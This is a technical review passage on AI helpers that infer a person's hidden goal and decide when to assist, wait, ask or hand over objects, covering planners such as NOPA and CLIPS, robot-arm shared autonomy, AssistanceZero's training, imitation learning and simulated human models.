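### Waiting and putting things back

NOPA uses the same subgoal scores to decide whether to help or wait. Its list of possible subgoals also includes every condition that was true at the start, such as a book being on the shelf. If the book is still there, this subgoal takes the helper no steps, saves the person nothing and disturbs nothing, so it scores exactly 0. When every other subgoal scores below 0, the best plan is empty and the helper stands still. If a handover were impossible in the kitchen scene, the helper would wait at first, because placing the plate scores −1.4. In Puig and colleagues' example of a table for three, the helper does nothing until the person has taken a fork at step 8.

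The helper can also use the same list to put back things it has moved. Suppose it has taken a fork out of a drawer and the person turns out not to need it. "The fork is in the drawer" was true at the start but is now false. Putting the fork back saves the person no time, but it brings the apartment closer to its original state. If each misplaced object adds one to *D*, returning the fork is worth 5 points minus the number of steps it takes. The helper returns it if that takes fewer than five steps and nothing else scores higher.

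The helper waits only when it finds nothing worth doing now. It never compares acting now with acting one step later, when it might know more. If putting the plate on the kitchen table scores slightly above 0 and nothing scores higher, the helper sets off at once, even if the person is about to turn towards one of the tables and make the goal clear.

### What NOPA's experiments show

Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with four other helpers in the 100 test episodes of Online Watch-And-Help, running each episode three times. NOPA had the highest speedup of the five, though none of them knew the goal and the oracle helper, which did, reached 1.29. The others chose their actions as follows:

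- One gave the ordinary hierarchical planner the single goal that the network considered most likely.
- One used NOPA's goal inference, made a separate plan for each remaining goal, and took the first action that most of the plans had in common.
- One sampled goals at random and pursued the subgoal that appeared most often in the plans for them, without inferring what this person wanted.
- One pursued a single random goal throughout.

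Comparing NOPA with the helper that chose by majority vote is the best test of NOPA's planner because both use the same goal inference. The majority-vote helper plans only subgoals that are part of a goal, so it never chooses to hand the person an object. It also doesn't consider whether the person is about to do the same thing. NOPA's planner can hand over objects and takes into account what the person is about to do. It can also wait or return objects. The comparison shows that these features help as a group, but not how much each one contributes.

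Planning for only the most likely goal also gave a lower speedup than NOPA, and the gap was larger when Puig and colleagues trained the network on 300 episodes instead of 6,000. This would make sense if planning for several goals matters most when the predictions are poor. But the single-goal helper also lacked NOPA's inverse planning, so some of the gap comes from how it inferred goals. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which they kept NOPA's planner and changed only what MindZero gave it. With one inferred goal instead of several, MindZero lost nearly half its speedup.

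Removing the disturbance term produced the 11.2% rise in unnecessary changes mentioned earlier, with hardly any effect on speed.

All these tests used a simulated person whose behaviour NOPA could predict unusually well. This matters for both the inference and the planner, whose estimates of steps saved depend on when the person would have done the work. Puig and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials with ten people, using ten of the test episodes. Participants worked alone or with NOPA, the likeliest-goal helper or the random-goal helper, without knowing which helper they had. The three helpers ranked in the same order as before, and NOPA's speedup with real people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person on the same episodes (p = 0.40). But with only ten episodes, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate drop.

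### Averaging the cost over the possible goals

CLIPS, the helper that interprets spoken requests, uses a more direct rule. For each action available to it, it estimates how much it would cost to reach each possible goal after taking that action. It averages these costs, weighted by the probability of each goal, and takes the action with the lowest average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(s, a)$$

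Here *b*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g*, and *Q*<sub>g</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and then doing whatever is best for that goal. The rule is called *QMDP* or *hindsight optimisation*. CLIPS has already estimated these costs to infer the goal, so it can reuse them to choose its actions.

In one of the puzzles that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, the person asks the helper to unlock a red door. There are two red doors, and the helper can't tell whether the person wants the blue gem or the green one. One door leads to both gems and the other does not. Suppose the other door is a slightly quicker way to the blue gem but useless for reaching the green one:

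| Helper's action | Steps left if the goal is blue | Steps left if the goal is green | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door that leads to both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unlock the other door | 9 | 18 | 13.5 |
| Wait one step | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |

The step counts are invented, but in the actual puzzle CLIPS also unlocked the door that serves both goals. With these numbers, unlocking the other door would be better only if the probability of the blue gem were above 0.89. Unlike NOPA's score, this average accounts for the consequences of a mistake for the person, because the 18 steps include the extra work caused by opening the wrong door.

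The row for waiting depends on the rule's main assumption, which is that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step. If the helper waits, the calculation assumes that it will then know the goal and choose the best door for it, which takes nine more steps for blue and ten for green. Formally, the rule swaps the order of two operations:

$$\sum_g b(g)\, \min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi} \;\le\; \min_{\pi} \sum_g b(g)\, V_g^{\pi}$$

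*V*<sub>g</sub><sup>π</sup> is the expected cost of reaching goal *g* if the helper follows policy π. The right side uses the best single policy for a helper that isn't told the goal but can respond to what the person does. The left side uses the best policy for each goal, as if someone had told the helper the goal. Knowing the goal can never make the best policy worse, so the left side is never larger than the right. The left side is also much easier to compute, because it only requires solving an ordinary planning problem for each goal.

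The assumption that the helper is about to learn the goal can make it hesitate. If the other door led to the blue gem in five steps instead of nine, waiting would have an average cost of 8.5, compared with 10 for the door that serves both gems and 11.5 for the other door, so the helper would wait. If the person's next move revealed nothing, the helper would repeat the calculation and wait again. The assumption also means that a helper following this rule never asks a question, a problem discussed in a later section.

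CLIPS's tests show little about how the rule behaves over time, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the helper's belief once it had heard the request, so it learned nothing more from the person during the rest of the task. CLIPS did well in that setting. In the gem puzzles, a helper that took the request literally made the person do 58% more work than CLIPS did, measured by the cost of their actions. A helper that used the same rule but inferred the goal only from the person's actions made them do 46% more work than CLIPS did.

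MindZero's helper in the block game Construction also averages over goals, and it adds rules for working alongside someone. It predicts which of the two blocks the person will fetch first and goes for the other one. It also gives way to the person and avoids blocking their path. Even with averaging, the helper kept turning around when GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash supplied the goals, because it recalculated the averages from a belief that kept changing.

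### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had earlier applied the expected-cost rule to a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. The robot adds its own movements to the person's without being told which object they want to pick up. The usual approach was to predict a single goal and help only once that goal seemed likely enough. When several objects are close together, that may not happen until the hand has almost reached the right one.

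Averaging over goals can let the robot help earlier, depending on where the hand is. Suppose there are two objects on a table and the person is equally likely to want either. If the hand is directly between them, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot adds nothing until the person's movements favour one of them. If both objects are ahead of the hand, moving forward brings it closer to both, so the robot can start helping at once.

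The robot has to respond quickly enough for the person to feel in control of the arm. Javdani and colleagues therefore calculated each goal's cost as if the person would let go of the joystick and the robot would finish alone. That made the costs simple enough to update 50 times a second. They argue that assuming the goal will soon be known does little harm here, because the person keeps providing evidence by moving the joystick.

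*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reports three user studies of the expected-cost rule. In the first, ten people picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joystick less with this rule than with a method that waited for a confident prediction. Yet they felt less in control, and one participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants tended to prefer the slower method, but this preference was not statistically significant.

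The second study used a harder task that matters to people who can't feed themselves. Participants had to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The arm could move in six ways, but the joystick controlled only two at a time, so participants had to keep switching between modes. The method that waited for a confident prediction gave no help 69% of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to start helping. By then, participants had already turned the fork to point downwards, which was the hardest part. The expected-cost rule turned the fork from the start, since every bite required it.

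With this rule, the 22 participants included in the analysis were faster, succeeded more often and switched modes less than with either the other method or the joystick alone. They also preferred it to the other method, even though they again felt less in control. A fully automatic robot was faster still, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

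The feeding study also revealed a problem with the rule. The robot's camera sometimes misjudged a bite's position slightly, and when a participant tried to correct the fork's position, the robot kept pushing it back. The rule accounted for uncertainty about which bite the person wanted, but not about where that bite was. Averaging over goals can't correct an error that affects the estimated cost of every action.

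In the third study, a person tied ribbons around four gift boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. They couldn't easily work on the same box at once, so the robot had to avoid the person's current goal instead of helping to achieve it. It averaged over the boxes the person might choose next and moved towards those they were less likely to need. Javdani and colleagues compared this with a robot that predicted the person's next box, committed to a different one and stopped watching until it had finished. When the robot averaged over the boxes, the 26 participants included in the analysis spent less time waiting for it and less time with a hand within eight centimetres of the robot's. Averaging did not clearly shorten the task, however, because a robot that has committed to one box can use a better motion planner and move there faster.

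## How is a helping policy learned?

A helping policy can learn by trial and error in thousands of simulated episodes or by copying a skilled helper. Learning is difficult because good help depends on a goal the helper can't see. In Watch-And-Help, Puig and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the helper the true goal throughout training.

### Learning to choose a subgoal, then to reach it

Puig and colleagues gave their learned helpers the same two levels as their planner, one to pick a subgoal and one to reach it.

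The high-level policy takes in the goal, the objects in view and a running memory of the episode, and chooses a type of object and a type of place. During training, the regression planner carried out each choice, so the policy only had to learn which subgoal to pursue. The helper received a reward of 2 whenever a goal predicate became true, regardless of who made it true, and a penalty of 0.1 at every step.

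Suppose a goal has four predicates and the person would take 60 steps to reach it alone. A helper that stands idle earns a reward of 4 × 2 − 60 × 0.1 = 2. If it fetches some of the objects and the pair finishes in 40 steps, it earns 4. The person would have satisfied all four predicates anyway, so the helper increases its reward only by saving time.

Puig and colleagues first trained this policy to do whole tasks alone, then continued training it beside the simulated person. The first stage teaches the policy what a goal requires, but only the second gives it an incentive to leave a plate for someone who is already reaching for it.

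The low-level policy trained separately, and always alone. In each episode it had to achieve one predicate by choosing a type of action (open, close, grab, put, walk or follow) and an object to apply it to. It received a reward of 0.05 for being close to the right object or place, and 10 for grabbing the right object or putting it where it belonged. An untrained policy would almost never get a plate onto a table by chance, so the small reward gave it something to learn from earlier. For the same reason, it trained on grabbing for 100,000 episodes and then on placing objects for 26,000, reusing the grabbing skill it had already learned.

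The *Hybrid* helper combines the learned high-level policy with the regression planner. The fully learned helper uses learned policies at both levels, and it did no better than a helper taking random actions. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place. Since both helpers share a high-level policy, the fault lies mainly in the lower level. The way the levels were combined may have made things worse, because the high-level policy had always worked with a planner that could reach its subgoals, and had little experience with subgoals that weren't reached.

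Neither helper learned to handle uncertainty about the person's goal, because both were given the true goal during training. In the tests they received an inferred goal and treated it as if it were the true one. A policy that is always told which table to set doesn't need to learn that handing over the plates is safer when the right table is uncertain.

### Learning what a person needs help with

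Some people don't want help with things they can do themselves. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a helper to estimate both what a person wants and what they can do. Their simulated person tries to make breakfast, make coffee or tidy a room, but may be unable to do some of the steps. Six numbers describe the person's abilities: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open, close, switch on and switch off things. If someone wants to put a potato in the microwave but can't open the door, the helper should open the door and leave the rest to them.

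Cao and colleagues trained the helper in two stages. In the first, the helper moved at random while a network learned to predict the simulated person's current goal and abilities from the last few observations, using the true values as labels. They then froze this network and trained a helping policy by reinforcement learning, with the network's internal features as input. Unlike a single inferred goal, these features can carry some of the network's uncertainty.

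The helper received a reward of 20 for completing one of the person's goals, but lost 30 if the person could have managed it alone, so unnecessary help scored −10. It also received small penalties for each step and for attempting impossible actions, such as opening an apple, and a penalty of 20 for an unfinished task.

The order of training mattered. Cao and colleagues left out the penalty for unnecessary help during a long warm-up, then added it for a shorter final phase. When they applied it from the start, the pair completed 18.1% of tasks, compared with 41.9% after a warm-up of the same length without it. A likely explanation is that an untrained helper that is penalized for some of its few successes learns to hold back before it learns to help.

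These are the main results. The necessity score is meant to show how much of the help was really needed:

| Helper | Tasks completed | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% | 0.05 |
| MCTS with the inferred goal | 17.8% | 0.27 |
| One policy trained end to end, no penalty | 26.7% | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 0.38 |
| Smart Help without the penalty | 48.8% | 0.46 |
| Smart Help | 48.3% | 0.50 |
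| MCTS with the true goal | 59.3% | 0.61 |

Separate inference clearly helped, since the policy trained end to end did much worse than Smart Help. The penalty raised the necessity score slightly, with almost no drop in completed tasks. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2024, so its score is not evidence about today's language models.

The evidence that estimating abilities leads to more considerate help is weaker. A planner that knew the goal but had no estimate of the person's abilities got the best necessity score. The person was often stuck in these tests, so knowing their goal was nearly enough to know what help they needed. The score is also hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues define it as the share of help that was necessary, counted as zero when the task fails. It should therefore never exceed the share of tasks completed, but several of the reported scores do.

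The tests also left out every case in which the person could finish the whole task alone, where an intrusive helper would do the most harm. No real people took part, and the fixed penalty of 30 stands in for their feelings. Someone who finds it painful to lift a heavy pan, but can do it, would probably welcome the help that this reward discourages.

### Why a single policy learns to do nothing

Smart Help's policy used a trained inference network. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to do without one in their Minecraft game, so their policy had to learn from reward alone how a person's moves reveal the house they want. They trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a popular algorithm that Cao and colleagues also used. PPO runs the policy, compares the reward that follows each action with the predicted reward, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely.

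At the start of training, nearly everything the helper builds is wrong. If it picks one of the ten block types at random for a given cell, it is right about one time in ten. With a reward of 1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward per block is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the helper stands still, it loses no reward, and the person keeps earning reward for both of them. Because building loses reward on average in the early data, the policy learns to build little or nothing. It then collects hardly any examples of building that works.

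Noise makes this trap hard to escape. As an invented example, suppose the helper has learned to place a block correctly 60% of the time, which is worth 0.2 on average. The reward is shared, so the total also includes whatever the person does next. If the person places 20 blocks and gets each one right 90% of the time, their part of the total typically varies by about 2.7 from one attempt to the next. The helper would need about 200 attempts to estimate the average total to within 0.2, the size of the benefit it is trying to detect. Real episodes last up to 1,500 steps, so there is much more noise to average over.

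Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the noise by rewarding the helper only for its own blocks. They also gave it an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block. Without the change in reward, the helper either wandered around or kept placing and breaking the same block. With both changes it became slightly useful, but the new reward also gave it an incentive to keep the person from building, a problem Laidlaw and colleagues warn about. If 100 blocks remain, the helper earns 50 by placing half of them and 100 by placing them all.

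Training the PPO network to also predict the house did not produce a better helper. The prediction could influence what the network learned, but PPO had no step that used the prediction to judge whether a particular block was worth placing.

### AssistanceZero: plan with learned predictions

AssistanceZero adds that step. It extends Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go through self-play by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules, which determine the position after any move and who has won. AssistanceZero is given the rules for how blocks behave, but it has to learn to predict what the person will do next and which blocks are correct.

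Its network is recurrent, which means that it keeps a memory of the episode as it goes along. From that history it produces four outputs, called *heads*:

- The *policy head* gives a probability for each action the helper could take.
- The *value head* estimates the total reward still to come.
- The *goal head* gives a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house.
- The *human-action head* gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

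The goal head predicts the block type of each cell rather than assigning a probability to every possible house, so with 1,100 cells and ten block types it needs only 11,000 probabilities. However, it can't directly express a link between cells. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the head can only give each cell even odds of being either. If the person then places one stone block, the network can change its predictions for the whole wall at once.

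To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a number of short simulations:

1. It picks a promising action for the helper.
2. It draws an action for the person from the human-action head.
3. It works out what the world would look like after both actions, and uses the goal head to estimate the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a sequence of actions it has not tried before, where the value head estimates the rest.
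5. It passes the result back to every action along the way, so that each one keeps an average of how well it has turned out.

In the first step, the search picks the helper action with the highest value of:

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

*Q*(*h*, *a*) is the average result of action *a* after history *h*, rescaled to between 0 and 1. π(*a* | *h*) is the probability the policy head gives the action, *N* is the number of times the search has tried an action, and *c* is a constant, here 1. Suppose that after 25 simulations the search has tried placing a block 15 times, with an average result of 0.7 and a policy probability of 0.5. It has tried breaking a block twice, with an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3. Placing scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 5/16 = 0.86 and breaking scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 5/3 = 1.0. The search tries breaking next despite its lower average,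 because two attempts are too few to rule it out.

Suppose the goal head gives a 70% chance that a cell should contain stone. The estimated immediate reward for placing stone there is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This estimate is positive only when the helper is more than 50% sure, so a helper with accurate predictions has a reason to build where it is confident and hold off elsewhere.

AssistanceZero scores each of the person's simulated actions with the prediction made after it. People usually place blocks where they want them, so each placement is evidence about the house. If the person places stone in a cell that the helper thought had only a 30% chance of being stone, the earlier prediction would value the move at −0.4 because it doesn't include that evidence. AssistanceZero scores the helper's own actions with the prediction made before them, since they reveal nothing about the goal. CLIPS leaves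 the helper's actions out of its goal inference for the same reason.

AssistanceZero's search estimates the value of waiting more realistically than the rule in CLIPS, which assumes that the goal will be known after the next step. In AssistanceZero's simulations, predictions about the goal change only as much as the person's simulated actions justify, so the search assigns little value to waiting when those actions would reveal little.

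### Five training signals

The network learns by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For each recorded step, the loss is:

$$\lambda_1 D(\pi_{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_2 (V - G)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p(\theta \mid h) + \lambda_4 D(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) - \lambda_5 \log p(a^H \mid h)$$

*D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

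- The first term pulls the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred. Over time, the policy learns to choose directly what the search would have chosen after many simulations.
- The second compares the value head's estimate *V* with *G*, the discounted reward that the pair went on to earn.
- The third rewards the goal head for giving the true house θ a high probability. If a cell should be stone, a prediction of 0.7 adds 0.36 to the loss before weighting, and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3.
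- The fourth keeps the goal head close to the predictions *p*<sub>old</sub> that it made when the step was first played. Laidlaw and colleagues added this because the head tended to fit the most recent houses too closely.
- The fifth rewards the human-action head for predicting what the person did.

Training alternates between playing and learning. In each round, 256 copies of the game run for 64 steps. The search chooses the helper's actions, and a fixed human model chooses the person's. The program stores these steps, samples about 65,000 stored steps, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The updated network then guides the search in the next round. After 500 rounds, the helper has played about eight million steps.

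This lets AssistanceZero keep learning where PPO gets stuck. A helper that stands still gets no reward signal about how to build, but its goal head can still learn from every move the person makes, because the simulator provides the true house as the correct answer. As the predictions improve, the search starts to find blocks worth placing, and the policy head learns to place them.

Without its recurrent layers, which give it memory, the helper contributed nothing. Removing the fourth term reduced the share of the house it built from 25% to about 18%, but the margins of error were around five points, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

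The trained helper also responds to corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too tall, and when the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the others without a programmed rule for doing so. The broken block changes the goal head's predictions for the whole row, so the remaining blocks no longer match the predicted goal either.

AssistanceZero combines a planner with a learned policy, but the planner matters mainly during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the policy head, the helper did just as well. The policy had already learned what it could from the search, at least for houses like those in training.

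The method needs a fast simulator, a model of the human, and the person's true goal in every training episode. A game can supply all three, but in a real kitchen there is no record of what the owner wanted. In MindZero, Zhang and colleagues trained goal inference without true goals, but they did not train the choice of actions, which they left to a planner.

AssistanceZero is also not guaranteed to find a good policy. The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do have a guarantee, for a person and a helper who both learn over many rounds. However, halving the average shortfall from the guaranteed level can take 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and helper share a source of random numbers. The algorithms' running time also grows with the number of possible hidden states, so they can't be used for 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses.

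### Learning by imitation

A helper can also learn by copying people, without any reward. Laidlaw and colleagues built two such helpers for comparison, modelling them on how companies train coding assistants and chatbots.

The first works like autocomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues had a model of human players build houses in 10,000 episodes, removed the plan of the house from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. As a helper, the network carries out the action it expects from the person. They made it favour likely actions by raising each probability to the power of 1/0.3 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002. In practice, the helper builds when it is confident about the person's next move and otherwise does little.

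The autocomplete helper predicts a person's next action, but taking that action may not be the best way to help. If the person is about to place the corner block of a wall, the helper tends to go for the same block, even though it might save more work by starting at the far end.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the second helper by training the autocomplete network further on recordings of an experienced player helping others. This expert could not see the plan either, so the recordings include waiting, guessing and correcting mistakes. The helper saved people very little work, even after the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. It had only nine episodes of expert help to learn from, so the result is weak evidence against imitation in general, and a much larger collection might have worked.

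With more recordings and a simpler goal, imitation has worked on a real robot. Xu, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Assist*, 2026) trained a robot arm to help a person assemble objects such as a toy chair at a table. For each task, they recorded 100 demonstrations in which one person assembled the object while another steered the robot. The robot learned to hand over a screwdriver or a bolt at the right moment without being asked. When they started from π0.5, a model already trained on many kinds of robot task, the robot completed all ten chair trials at normal speed. A network without that earlier training succeeded for only one of the two orders in which the person could build the chair.

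Timing was the main problem. The robot predicts its next 16 movements at once, a little over a second's worth, and carries out some of them before looking again. At a recorded moment just before the person reaches out for the screwdriver, the camera shows someone who isn't ready, but the next 16 movements already include the handover. The network therefore learns that a picture of someone who isn't ready is sometimes followed by a handover. Xu and colleagues call this *action leakage*.

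Even rare mistakes of this kind add up during a long wait. If the robot made a prediction every 0.8 seconds, and one in 100 started a handover too early, it would make nearly four false starts in five minutes. In a small test, a robot that carried out 12 movements at a time offered the screwdriver too early about seven times in five minutes while the person sat still.

Xu and colleagues stopped the premature handovers without retraining. The robot generates 16 candidate predictions, favours those that keep it near a place where it waited in the demonstrations, and pulls its arm back towards that place. With this change, its average reaction time rose from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

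In a study with 16 people, this version was faster and needed fewer restarts than a more cautious version that carried out only four movements before looking again. Eleven people preferred it. But it made more small mistakes and bumped into people's hands more often, an average of 0.5 times per person versus 0.06. Carrying out more movements between looks makes the robot smoother but slower to react to a hand in its way.

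These tasks involve much less goal inference than Minecraft does. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, and the robot could infer what the person needed from a single moment. The results show that imitation can teach a helper when and how to assist with a familiar task, but not that it can teach it to infer an unfamiliar goal from a long series of clues.

### Training language models to help

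Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the assistance game to language models. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the task was done. The helper would have a reason to ask questions, since asking takes one message and a misunderstanding can lose the whole reward. Because the judge can read the true task, the helper would also gain nothing by fooling the person unless it could fool the judge too.

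Several groups have since trained language models in this general way. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) treats the user's hidden goal as part of a POMDP and has a language model play the user. The paper notes that users with the same goal may phrase their requests very differently, which adds another source of noise. Its method derives a reward for each turn, so the helper doesn't have to learn from one final score which message made the difference.

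*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to choose between thinking, asking a question and answering. The model has no explicit belief about what the user means, and it learns when a question is useful from a reward for each turn. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same request. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and the algorithm makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. Comparing attempts at the same request keeps the algorithm from reinforcing a poor strategy just because the request was easy.

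Designers can also control what the helper has to find out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of complete specifications, varying how much is missing and how many exchanges the helper is allowed. The complete specification provides a known correct answer, which real conversations lack. *PACT* (2026) takes a related approach, using reinforcement learning to teach a household robot when to ask a simulated person for clarification over several days of chores.

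AssistanceZero doesn't transfer easily to conversation because its goal head fills in a fixed grid of blocks, and no such grid covers everything a person might ask for. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model keep a list of possible goals in plain words and revise it as the conversation continues. In three kinds of open-ended task, the model's behaviour matched people's preferences more closely with this list than when it relied on the conversation alone.

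It is also unclear how much special training a language model needs. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a helper that keeps a similar list and estimates whether a question would improve the result. REVOIR had no training for the task. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the person's hidden preferences. A version of the same language model that had been trained to ask questions asked about five times as many and satisfied 44% of the preferences.

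Part of REVOIR's lead came from examples of other people's preferences in its prompt, but it still satisfied about 50% without them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that mostly teach a model to imitate good conversations, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from reinforcement learning. REVOIR must also simulate possible answers before each decision, the kind of repeated work that AssistanceZero's policy learned to do without.

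## What model of the person should a helper be trained with?

AssistanceZero learned to help by playing about eight million steps with a program that simulated a person. Most other helpers also depend on a model of the person. A planner uses one to judge which goals would explain the person's actions and to estimate when the person would do a job without help. A learned policy trains with one and adapts to its habits. If the model is wrong, the planner may leave a job to a person who won't do it, and the policy may have learned to help a partner who behaves unlike real people.

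### Training with copies of itself

Programs can learn to beat people at chess or Go without a human model, through *self-play*, which means training against copies of themselves. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this works because those games are competitive. In their example of a competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points, and a mistake by the opponent raises its score to 7. In their cooperative example, the program makes the first move towards a joint result worth 8, and a mistake by the partner leaves both players with 1, the worst possible outcome.

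They tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. They recorded people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens. For each kitchen, they trained two networks to imitate the players, each on half of the recordings. One network was the training partner for a helper, and the other stood in for the person in tests.

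Helpers trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person. In one kitchen with two pots, they had learned to use only the top one. When their partner filled the bottom pot, they stood waiting for soup from the top. Helpers trained with the imitation network used both pots and scored much higher.

The planners that Carroll and colleagues tested had the same problem. One that assumed a perfect partner scored much lower with the simulated person, largely because the simulated person moved more slowly than the assumed partner. The planner did better when it was given the exact model of the simulated person, but it got stuck in loops when it was given the other imitation network, which was similar to that model but not identical. A planner can therefore be very sensitive to small errors in its human model, though these planners may have been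 unusually fragile because they treated the person's next action as certain.

Sixty people then each played with one of three helpers. The helper trained with the imitation network scored significantly higher overall than the two trained only with other programs, but its lead was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned how an inflexible partner behaved and kept out of its way, which the imitation networks couldn't do.

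They also considered whether the imitation network helped only because it was less predictable and so exposed the helper to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if a helper trained in many different kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) later tried a version of this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, kept copies from early, middle and late in training so that the partners varied in skill, and then trained a helper with the whole group. The helper also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting what its partner will do.

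Seventy-three people played with this helper and five others in two kitchens it had never seen, and it scored highest. Variety can therefore replace a good deal of human data. However, none of the six helpers had trained with an imitation of people, so the study doesn't show whether variety works better than imitation. Overcooked is also easier than goal assistance in one respect, because both players already know what earns points, so the variety has to cover how people play but not what they want.

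### The simulated person in Watch-And-Help

Puig and colleagues decided against imitation for Watch-And-Help because they thought it wouldn't reliably complete long tasks in homes where many objects are out of sight. Their simulated person instead uses the planner described earlier, with the same limited view of the apartment as the helper. The planner's search is short, so its plans are reasonable but not always the best. They also gave the simulated person a rule for closing cabinets after using them, to make it look more like someone at home.

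Eight raters watched videos of real people and the simulated person doing the same 30 tasks. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the character behaved like a human with the given goal. The simulated person averaged 3.38 and real people 3.72, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.19). But the sample was small, and the reported statistics are compatible with either no gap or one of about 0.85 points, which would be large on this scale.

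According to the raters' comments, real people didn't look for objects in unlikely places, while the simulated person sometimes searched rooms in a strange order. That order would make sense if the simulation treated a plate as equally likely to be in the bathroom or the kitchen. A helper with information about where things are may save this simulated person more time than it would save a real one.

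Both kinds of video showed someone working alone, so the ratings don't measure how realistically the simulated person responds to help. This response was its clearest failing in the trials with real people. When the helper had the wrong goal, real people worked around it instead of competing with it as the simulated person did.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for their building game. They trained two by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, to earn as much reward as possible building a known house. Three were networks that imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with search, a method called *piKL*. The recordings came from only 18 episodes by five people, who built alone in half of the episodes and with an experienced player's help in the other half. Imitation and piKL each had one version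 based on the solo episodes, one on the helped episodes, and one on all the recordings.

The main measure of prediction was *cross-entropy*. For each action a person took, it takes the probability that the model had given to that action, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid \text{situation at } t)$$

A lower score is better. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to two actions that the person takes, its score is (0.69 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.001, its score is 3.51, because giving a very low probability to an action the person takes raises the score sharply.

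| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
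| piKL, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person took, which is good when there are more than 20,000 actions. The PPO model's 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000, which is worse than giving every action the same probability, including the impossible ones. One likely reason is that a correct block earns the same reward whenever someone places it. A person might build a wall row by row, while a model that only maximises reward can learn any efficient order and give the others very little probability.

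The imitation models predict single actions well but build much too slowly, because their small errors compound. A model that errs on one step in 100 has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Each mistake can also lead to a situation that is missing from the recordings, such as a block floating beside a half-built wall, where the next mistake is more likely. The imitation networks in Overcooked had similar trouble. They sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, until Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a stuck player take a random action.

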